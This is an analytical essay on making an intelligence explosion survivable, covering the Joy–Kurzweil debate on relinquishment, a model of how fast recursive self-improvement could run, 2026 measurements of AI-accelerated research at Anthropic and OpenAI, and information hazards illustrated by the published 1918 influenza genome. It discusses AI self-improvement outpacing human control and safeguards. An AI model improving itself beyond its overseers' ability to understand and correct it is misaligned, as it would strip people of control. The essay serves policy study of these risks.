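# Relinquishment, defence or prohibition: the options for making an intelligence explosion survivable

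## The dispute between Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil

An intelligence explosion is a period of recursive self-improvement, in which each artificial intelligence (AI) system designs a better one and each advance speeds the next. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that scientists have predicted something like this for decades and expect it to produce systems beyond human comprehension. Such systems are usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, says that a century of technological progress could occur in a few years, and lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the consequences.

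A soft landing is an intelligence explosion in which people survive and remain in control because safeguards keep pace with capabilities. It differs from a "soft takeoff", which refers to speed. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, contrasts a swift, disruptive hard takeoff with a soft one, in which machines improve slowly and stay fairly stable. A soft takeoff would give people more time to prepare, though they could waste it. A hard takeoff could still end in a soft landing if the safeguards were ready beforehand.

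The argument over how to improve the odds of surviving an intelligence explosion is older than the present AI industry, and much of it goes back to Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil. In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and had co-chaired a presidential advisory committee on information technology. He proposed relinquishment, which means deliberately not pursuing, publishing or building something because it is too dangerous. Kurzweil, an inventor and AI entrepreneur whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had helped prompt Joy's worries, replied that October.

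Joy and Kurzweil argued about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which Joy called GNR. Both men counted AI as part of robotics. AI seemed the most remote of these technologies at the time. In *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper account of Joy's essay, Dixon (2000) called the worry about robots more far-out because machine intelligence was still so feeble.

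### Joy's argument

Joy first made the case in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, which the academy later printed as Joy (2000), *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*. He began by predicting that by 2029 manufacturers should be able to build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 1999, which would take twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months. He expected this computing power to be combined with a growing ability to manipulate matter atom by atom, and he acknowledged that the combination could cure diseases, make goods much cheaper and perhaps end poverty.

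In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy explains the danger of self-replication to Casey Walker by comparing a bomb with the flu. People build a bomb in a factory, someone sets it off, and the harm stops there. A flu virus uses its host's body to make copies of itself, then spreads to the next host and does the same. Once a person can release something that copies itself, the size of the initial release no longer limits the damage, since thirty doublings turn one copy into about a billion.

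Joy feared a different disaster from each of the three fields. Genetics could produce a "white plague", a designed disease that kills selectively, a name Joy took from a Frank Herbert novel. Nanotechnology could produce "gray goo", a mass of tiny replicating machines that spreads until it has destroyed the living world. In robotics, Dixon relates, Joy thought it was only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. Such robots would be carrying out recursive self-improvement, and this part of the essay bears most directly on an intelligence explosion.

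Replication also makes motives matter less. Joy told Walker that a disaster could come from a nation, a company or one person, and that it could start with an accident or with two harmless things combining unexpectedly. He said he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen and disastrous outcome. If he is right, laws that only stop terrorists would not be enough.

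Joy next argued that more people would be able to do the damage. The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century often required large-scale activity, such as uranium processing, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. The new technologies, he wrote, would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". As biology and nanotechnology become matters of computation, design moves from the laboratory to the computer. The barrier to entry eventually disappears, and a design, unlike plutonium, can be copied for free. In a news report on the essay, Markoff (2000) gave another of Joy's reasons for expecting trouble, which was that armed forces had controlled many of the older dangerous technologies, while commerce was driving most of the new ones.

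Of the three fields, this step fits genetics best, since a pathogen's genome is a text that anyone can copy. It fits the most advanced AI less well, because developers train the strongest models in very large data centres, which, like uranium plants, take more than knowledge to build. Once trained, however, a model is a file that can be copied.

Joy then considered two ways out and rejected both. The first was to leave Earth and spread through space, but he thought the dangers would probably travel with the colonists or catch up with them, and the people who stayed behind would face them anyway. The second was to build defensive shields, which he thought nobody could make good enough in time. He called "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" the only realistic alternative. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and wrote that verifying compliance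 would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. He also thought time was short, and judged that the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, had begun some fifteen years too late.

Joy arrives at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, so his argument is only as strong as his case against each one. If defences can work, relinquishment is no longer the only realistic course. His conclusion is also vaguer than his premises. Dixon remarked that Joy offered few practical approaches. Joy himself wrote that people would first have to agree, as a species, on what they wanted, and that only then might they understand what they "can and should relinquish". The phrase "certain kinds of knowledge" could mean the genome of one virus or the whole of nanotechnology. Kurzweil took Joy to mean whole fields, and much of their dispute depends on that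 reading.

Joy was not confident that the proposal would succeed, either. He told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. He said a technological species could expect to survive its own market-driven inventions, "but not without additional care".

### The survival odds

Joy quoted two estimates to show how serious the danger was. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at at least 30 per cent. Kurzweil believed that humanity had a better than even chance of surviving, but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

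Both numbers are estimates, not measurements. Leslie's comes from his 1996 book *The End of the World*, where he writes that he is inclined to put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps 70 per cent. Joy was concerned with the next few decades, and a constant risk that adds up to 30 per cent over 500 years is about 7 per cent per century.

In a newspaper article earlier that year, Leslie described how he arrived at such figures. He first went through the known threats, from nuclear war to damage to the ozone layer, and reached a "guesstimate" of 5 per cent for extinction within five centuries. Then, as Leslie (1996) reports in *The end is nigh*, he raised it to 40 per cent because of the cosmologist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. Roughly one in ten of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, so if humanity dies out soon, a person alive today has a fairly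 ordinary place in human history. If humanity lasts for many more centuries or colonises the galaxy, that person belongs to an exceptionally early group, perhaps one in 10,000 of all humans or far fewer. Leslie concludes that, since people should hesitate to think themselves so exceptional, they should give more weight to early extinction.

Leslie used a lot of discretion in applying Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for such cases. One in ten is a thousand times as likely as one in 10,000, so under the rule his starting odds of 5 to 95 become 5,000 to 95, a probability of about 98 per cent. Leslie gave 40 per cent in the article and about 30 per cent in the book. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, reviewing the book in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), complained that Leslie listed the risks at length and then declined to combine them by standard actuarial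 methods.

Kurzweil's estimate has even less support, because it is a remark with no derivation. The two numbers are evidence that well-informed people took the danger seriously, but they don't measure how much a ban would reduce it, which anyone choosing between policies would need to know. Joy's expectation was milder than the figures he had quoted. In *How much do we need to know?*, Huang's (2006) interview with him for *New Scientist*, he said that he did not believe humans would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess".

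### Kurzweil's reply

In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil writes that he shares Joy's concerns, that he helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and that in public debates he usually ends up defending Joy against people who call the scenarios impossible. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

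If anything, Kurzweil expected faster change than most of Joy's readers did. He argued that people assume progress will continue at its present rate, when the rate itself is doubling about every ten years. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His arithmetic holds if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives a total of 20,460 years. The weak point is the doubling time, which depends on Kurzweil's own way of counting major shifts in technology.

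Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about how much people should relinquish, which he called the "granularity" of relinquishment, and he distinguished three levels. At the widest, people renounce all technology. Kurzweil ascribed this position to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and rejected it as neither desirable nor feasible. At the middle level, people give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. This is broad relinquishment, or prohibition when law enforces it. Kurzweil placed Joy here and called the position untenable. At the narrowest level, people give up specific items while the field goes on. Kurzweil called this fine-grained relinquishment and wanted it to be part of every responsible technologist's professional ethics. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, calling on engineers not to develop physical devices able to replicate in a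 natural environment.

Kurzweil's main reason for stopping at the narrowest level of relinquishment is that the benefits and dangers of technology are entangled. He quotes Kaczynski, at first without naming him, who argues that modern technology is a single system from which nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good, because medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computer science, and on a rich society that can pay for the equipment. Joy had also quoted Kaczynski and admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning". Kurzweil agrees with Kaczynski about the entanglement but, unlike him, thinks the benefits are far larger than the harms. He asks whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments are cancelled because someone might misuse the same methods.

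Kurzweil used nanotechnology as his example. Governments have no central project to close, because many separate teams make things smaller for many different reasons, and each step looks harmless. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kurzweil (2003) estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, or about 175 by volume. At that rate, most technology would count as nanotechnology by the 2020s. A law against the field would have to draw a line somewhere in a gradual process with no visible boundary.

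This is a good argument against banning nanotechnology as such, but as a general principle it proves less than Kurzweil wanted. If good and bad were inseparable at every level, fine-grained relinquishment, which he supported, would fail as well. Since they can sometimes be separated, any proposed ban should be judged by how much of the benefit would be lost with the thing it forbids. A ban on nanotechnology in 2000 would probably have lost most of the benefit, while the loss from a ban on superintelligence depends on how much people could gain from AI below that level.

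Kurzweil's other main reason was economic. He wrote that in a competitive world, giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". That is plausible for a country that gives up advancement in general, alone. The argument is weaker for a country that gives up one narrow technology, and weaker still if all its rivals give it up too, because they would all forgo the gains but none would fall behind the others. Joy had a collective decision in mind from the start, and he named an arms race as perhaps the greatest risk. Kurzweil thought competitive pressure would prevent relinquishment, while Joy saw the same pressure as a reason to agree on relinquishment before a race began.

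Kurzweil raised two further objections that opponents of broad bans still rely on. The first is that such bans need a totalitarian state. He told the committee that nanotechnology is part of nearly everything, so people could not give it up without giving up essentially all technology, and only a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario" could enforce that.

Kurzweil also argues that bans drive research underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation. The least responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, would then be the only ones with deadly expertise. He concludes that the world would lose the benefits of the research and face worse dangers.

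### Where the two sides went next

Other critics rejected a premise that Joy and Kurzweil shared, that anyone could foresee these technologies. Michael Dertouzos, of the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science, opposed relinquishment in a magazine column, arguing that people had shown they could not judge where technologies were heading. Kurzweil wrote in to object, and *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* records the exchange that followed. Kurzweil argued that people need not foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in a college laboratory that can make self-replicating pathogens. Dertouzos replied that nobody had any basis for asserting that machine intelligence would or would not arrive. Kurzweil had the stronger argument. Uncertainty about what is coming is a reason to doubt precise forecasts like his own, but it gives no assurance of safety, and the progress of AI since then has made Dertouzos's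 agnosticism much harder to defend.

Joy's later proposals were narrower than the essay had led people to expect. In the interview with Huang, he objected to publishing pathogens' gene sequences and suggested using insurance to build the price of catastrophe into the cost of doing business. His venture-capital firm had just raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. In Kurzweil's terms, Joy was combining fine-grained relinquishment with defence. But he was still not optimistic about defence. In a TED talk excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, he said that more technology could not solve a problem with the management of technology.

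The preference for narrow measures has lasted, partly for new reasons. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog essay on ways that AI could go badly, favours restrictions tailored to specific, measurable risks over broad ones based on hypothetical risks. While Kurzweil worried about lost cures and growth, the essay warns that a broad restriction could leave advanced AI, and with it control over everyone else, to a small group of unelected people.

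There are three options for making an intelligence explosion survivable, and they can be combined. People can relinquish narrowly, by withholding specific information and not building certain designs or running certain experiments. They can build defences before the threat exists. Or they can prohibit a whole line of development, as campaigners have proposed for superintelligence since 2025. Kurzweil supported the first two. His objections about totalitarianism and underground research apply mainly to prohibition, and how strong they are depends on what a ban covers and how easily inspectors could detect a breach.

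## How fast AI could improve itself, and why speed matters to the choice

Every way of making an intelligence explosion survivable takes time to put in place. Scientists who want to withhold a dangerous design have to recognise the danger and persuade everyone else who has the design to do the same. Engineers have to develop, test and install a defence. Governments have to negotiate a ban, write it into law and train inspectors. People can do much of this after a danger becomes visible, and correct mistakes as they go, if AI improves slowly, but if it improves fast enough, only measures already in place will help.

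In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue beneficial goals. On those figures, a year's delay reduces the overall risk as long as it adds less than one point of risk from other sources. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points a year. Nuclear war and engineered pathogens, which a well-behaved superintelligence might have helped to prevent, could add much more.

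McAleese describes these estimates as very uncertain, and they assume that safety work proceeds at a steady rate per calendar year. At that rate, an explosion lasting 20 months leaves time to remove less than two of the fifty points. AI systems could improve the outlook by speeding up safety work too, but the parts of a safeguard that depend on factories, field trials or parliamentary votes would speed up least.

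In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

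### A model of self-improvement

The standard way to reason about the speed of self-improvement is a simple model from the economics of research. Let S be the amount of work AI software can do on a fixed stock of computers. If AI does all the research, doubling S doubles the research effort, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

Extra effort speeds progress up. Each doubling of effort multiplies the pace by 2^a, where a is the return to research effort. If a is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. It will often be lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work or queue for the same machines. At the same time, new ideas become harder to find, since researchers pick the easy ones first. Each doubling of S therefore divides the pace by 2^b, where b measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Together these give

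growth rate of S = k × S^(a − b)

where the constant k sets the starting pace.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. If a is greater than b, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the intervals shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. If a equals b, doublings come at regular intervals, as in Kurzweil's forecast that the rate of progress would double every ten years. If a is less than b, growth slows, even though AI is doing all the research.

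Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The table gives the result for three pairs of values, with the starting level of software set at 1.

| a | b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Series ends after | Software level at 12 months | Software level at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 times | about 20 months | 5.8 | past the end |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 times | about 7.5 years | 4.2 | 23 |
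| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.07 times | never | 3.8 | 12 |

Growth cannot actually reach infinity. Well before the end of the series, software would run into the limits of the available computers, the time that experiments take, or the best performance that any program can get out of given hardware. The end date is the time by which growth must have hit a limit like these, and the model does not predict how capable AI would be by then.

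If work on a safeguard that takes 12 months to build starts on the first day, the safeguard is ready when software has improved four to six times over. The three cases hardly differ then, but they differ a great deal if work starts late. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, a safeguard begun after about eight and a half months will not be ready before the series ends. At eight and a half months, software is only about three times as good as at the start, so many people may see no reason for alarm.

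If a is 0.6, people have more than six years to begin, but growth still eventually becomes too fast for them, with doublings coming every three months in less than four years. If a is 0.4, doublings slow down, which favours the people building safeguards. After about seven years a doubling takes 12 months, as long as the safeguard itself, and later ones take longer. The two values look close, and no evidence so far is precise enough to rule out either.

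### Measurements from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most detailed measurement of the pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, the computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. The data also covered unreleased models and employee surveys, though METR did not have unrestricted access to those models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams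 Building AI* (2026).

METR's main yardstick was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and a comparison that included every developer's models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice", but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

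METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR there were "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

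Benchmark scores support the claim that progress sped up, though readers can argue about how to fit the curve. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up is harder to trust because it depends largely on evidence that outside readers cannot inspect. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. A smaller concern is that a member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Another is that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, and progress on less clear-cut work may not have doubled.

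According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the project of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. This gap bears directly on the chances of a soft landing, because a doubled pace is less alarming if safety work has doubled too, and the check might have helped show whether it has.

Measurement takes time, like any other safeguard. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. In the fastest of the three cases above, the third doubling takes about thirteen weeks.

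OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks what goes into the company's research, such as the use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps), and what comes out, such as experiments and lines of code changed. It also estimates how often agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the work of writing the code that runs finished models for users.

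OpenAI had to estimate how long each task would take a person, and the agents' success rate doesn't measure how much they speed up research. Suppose research consisted only of such tasks, and that agents finished 46 per cent of them instantly while people did the rest at their old pace. Research would then go at most 1.85 times as fast. At 90 per cent the limit would be ten times, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Partial automation therefore gives a fairly small speed-up until it is nearly complete, when the speed-up becomes very large. OpenAI's researchers are already spending heavily on agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher, though OpenAI still considers people central to the work.

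### What the measurements imply about the returns to research

The 2026 figures allow rough estimates of a, the return to research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to infer how fast algorithms are improving. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her account, a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If capability grows twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, all the extra growth must come from the algorithms, which means they are improving two to three times as fast as before.

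Improving algorithms takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which makes progress proportional to the square root of labour. Research labour must then have risen by a factor of about four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, reported that internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

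OpenAI's success rates make a tenfold or twelvefold gain look high, but they don't contradict it outright, because a failed attempt by an agent can still save a person time and agents take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. Still, Cotra's number is deduced from a model, and an informal self-report that agrees with it only weakly confirms it.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that differs slightly from Cotra's. In it, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With those weights, the labour needed for Cotra's two- to threefold gain falls to between 3.5 and 7.4 times. If AI labour grows in step with S and computing power stays fixed, a is 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula and 0.5 in Cotra's. Self-improvement would then accelerate only if b were lower than a. The value of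 a would be higher if better software produced cleverer AI researchers as well as more of them.

Economists have raised a stronger objection, that experiments are a bottleneck. If research needs labour and computing power in nearly fixed proportions, extra AI researchers will wait for machines, and a will be close to zero. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the 2026 results rule out the strongest version of this view. He argues that progress has roughly doubled even though labour has grown much faster than before and computing power has not. He still finds it plausible that the bottleneck will tighten later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, in which case progress would slow if the supply of computers stopped growing.

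Tadepalli disputes the premise that only labour has accelerated. METR ruled out growth in training compute, but experiments also use compute, and a company whose researchers were several times as productive would have a strong incentive to give them more of it. If labour and experiment compute both doubled relative to their old trends, the pace of progress would double under Greenblatt's formula, with labour responsible for about 55 per cent of the gain. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at under half, compared with METR's figure of 80 per cent.

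This is an inference from incentives, and one could reply that AI also caused the extra spending by making experiments more worthwhile. But if Tadepalli is right, Davidson's case against the strong bottleneck is much weaker. This matters for policy. If self-improvement needs ever more computing power for experiments, a government can slow it by limiting that power, and Tadepalli favours rules of this kind. If labour can largely replace experiments, such a limit does much less, and a proposal to ban recursive self-improvement would have to cover the research itself.

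### The case for a gradual course

Kurzweil's hope for a gradual course depends on people merging with AI. He expects them to add computing power to their brains little by little, so that no separate species of machine leaves humanity behind. But connecting computers to brains requires new devices, surgery and years of clinical trials, while software can improve in months. In the fastest case in the table, the whole series ends before a typical trial would. Merging might help people keep up if AI improves gradually, but it isn't a reason to expect that AI will.

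A better argument starts from measurements showing that progress has sped up before, without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best scores on the ECI to April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers) to work through a problem before answering it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three measures showed an acceleration. For those three, a pair of straight lines predicted the data better than any other curve tested, including the ever-steepening curve that the model produces when a is greater than b. This suggests a single jump to a higher speed.

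*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread with later entries on METR's report, applies the same idea to Anthropic. It attributes the acceleration of 2024 to OpenAI and says Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had sped up progress a second time, the industry's leading edge should now be improving about four times as fast as it originally did. Instead, each company has doubled its pace once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

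Anthropic's own account of Mythos, a model it introduced in 2026, offers some support for this. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. The article also lists larger training runs as a likely cause, although METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the wider acceleration.

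METR partly accepts the rival explanation. It agrees that other causes were at work in late 2025 and credits AI mainly with the pace today. Cotra explains why the cause might have shifted. As ideas get harder to find, keeping up a doubled pace takes more and more labour, and the human workforce is not growing any faster. But OpenAI kept up its own doubled pace after 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it, so a doubled pace that lasts is poor evidence that AI is causing it. The evidence that might settle the question is in the redacted part of METR's report.

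Epoch AI's straight lines are also a weak guide to the future. The model describes a world in which AI does the research, whereas people did nearly all of it for most of the period Epoch AI studied. The lines suggest that no runaway process had begun, but they don't show what will happen once agents can do all the research.

### The case for a sudden course

Cotra expects better AI to speed up the researchers, who then produce better AI sooner. A simple extrapolation of the 2026 figures would bring superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar date for full recursive self-improvement and notes that METR found no clear bottleneck to it. He also cites forecasts that proved too cautious, such as Greenblatt's that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd,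 who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI could be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027.

Cotra and Mowshowitz both call the one-year extrapolation naive, and the table shows why. Whether the intervals keep shortening depends on a − b, and a small change in that difference turns months into years. METR found no bottleneck, but its analysis covers only the next year or so, and Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

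Davidson separates two claims that the argument for a sudden intelligence explosion tends to treat as one. He regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research. He finds moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once AI does that research, and concludes that things "could go either way".

Davidson reaches this view by considering each step of the feedback loop. Better models have increased the supply of research labour much more than he had expected, and that labour has raised total research effort somewhat more than he had expected, with the reservation about computing power. A given amount of effort also seems to produce slightly more progress than he had thought, partly because reinforcement learning made advances easier to find. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up should put more weight on this last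 point, since something must explain it. That doesn't quite follow, because a new technique can raise the pace once, which in the model means a larger k, without changing a or b.

Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerates further, and thinks the world could not cope with that. At three times the old pace, a defence that takes 12 months to build would have to deal with advances that used to take three years.

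Governments also cannot wait to learn which course AI is on. The clearest sign of a sudden course would be a doubling noticeably faster than the one before it. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the second doubling ends after a little over ten months. That leaves about ten more months, which is too few for a safeguard that takes a year.

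## Withholding dangerous information

Withholding information is the narrowest kind of relinquishment. Scientists continue their research and publish most of what they learn, but keep certain results secret. Withholding is also the quickest safeguard to adopt, because an author or editor can decide in an afternoon not to publish something. How long the secret lasts depends on what it is, how many people know it and how hard it would be to rediscover.

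### Information hazards

The problem is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes false information, which can also do harm but which people can correct.

Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb, from idea hazards, which come from general ideas. A general idea may be all that a capable reader needs to work out the details. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help imitators, who then know that their effort won't be wasted. Withholding works better for data than for ideas, because an author can easily leave a long sequence out of a paper and a reader can't guess it,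 whereas an idea may fit in one sentence that anyone can repeat.

Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to a potent fact that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a public warning about one of them shortens the search. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

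He writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the information does more good than harm and ignorance has dangers of its own. He warns that secrecy has often served the people who control it. He also thinks scholars are biased in favour of their own fields, and suggests that outsiders should help decide which research to promote. That bias is hard to avoid because the people who know most about a dangerous result are usually the ones who want to publish it.

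Proposals for withholding mostly follow the same steps. Someone identifies dangerous information before it becomes public and judges that the likely misuse outweighs the benefit of openness. The people who hold it then publish the general finding without the details a reader would need to repeat the work. Finally, a gatekeeper shares those details with users who need them and have passed a check. Without that last step, the details stay secret from everyone, including defenders.

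### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005, American government and university scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918–19, which killed about 50 million people. They put the full genome in GenBank, a public database, because the journal *Science* required this before publishing their paper.

Kurzweil objected within days, asking the government in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) to take the sequence down. Later that month, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) made the case together in *A recipe for destruction*, a *New York Times* article that called the publication "extremely foolish". They agreed about this one genome, although five years earlier they had disagreed about giving up whole fields.

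They described the genome as "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction" and argued that it was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb. One reason was Joy's point from 2000 that a virus, unlike a bomb, needs no rare raw materials. The other was that an atomic bomb in a city might kill a million people, while a contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions, or hundreds of millions by some estimates. They reasoned that nobody should have published the genome, since no responsible scientist would publish exact plans for an atomic bomb.

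Kurzweil and Joy suggested that scientists publish particular insights, such as which mutation might explain the virus's severity, but share the complete sequence only with colleagues who could give suitable security assurances. They did not ask anyone to stop the research. In an earlier statement, Kurzweil had proposed stricter rules, under which recipients would have to show a need to know, pass a security investigation and sign a secrecy agreement backed by criminal penalties. He also wanted Congress to ban such sequences from the government's public websites. In the joint article, he and Joy called for international agreements on publication and a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. The Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication* extended the argument to nanotechnology, noting that the virus is a natural system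 of molecular machines and that the same comments would apply to artificial ones.

*Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (Fauci and Gerberding, 2005), written by the heads of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave their reasons for supporting publication before the article appeared. They expected the findings to help scientists notice dangerous changes in H5N1, a bird flu then spreading in Asia, and to suggest targets for drugs and vaccines. They said the techniques were not new and that anyone with the will and the means could already use them. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on legitimate biological research that others could misuse, had unanimously endorsed publication.

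Fauci and Gerberding added that enforcing a worldwide ban on research into such viruses would be "impossible and counterproductive". Even if they were right, that objection doesn't apply to a proposal that restricts only the sequence and lets the research continue. They also weighed "certain benefits" against "theoretical risks", although both the benefits and the risks were forecasts in 2005.

The review had little power to change the outcome. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, *Science*'s editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, later wrote that he had consulted the heads of the main health agencies, who all favoured publication. At the last minute the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the NSABB examine the paper as well. Kennedy maintained that *Science* could and would have published it whatever the board decided,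 because a government directive allowed any unclassified research to be published. In an accompanying editorial, the Nobel laureate Phillip Sharp wrote that the involvement of public agencies, scientists and journals might reassure readers that the system was working.

Seven years later, Taubenberger, Baltimore and colleagues listed the benefits in *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Virus*. The clearest came in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Research on the 1918 virus had shown that the new virus was closely related to it and that, in animals, immunity to one protected against the other. Older people, who had been exposed to early descendants of the 1918 virus, were therefore at less risk than usual, so health authorities could give the first scarce doses of vaccine to the young. This cross-protection also means that Kurzweil and Joy's estimate of the death toll is probably too high for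 today's population, much of which has some immunity to the 2009 virus.

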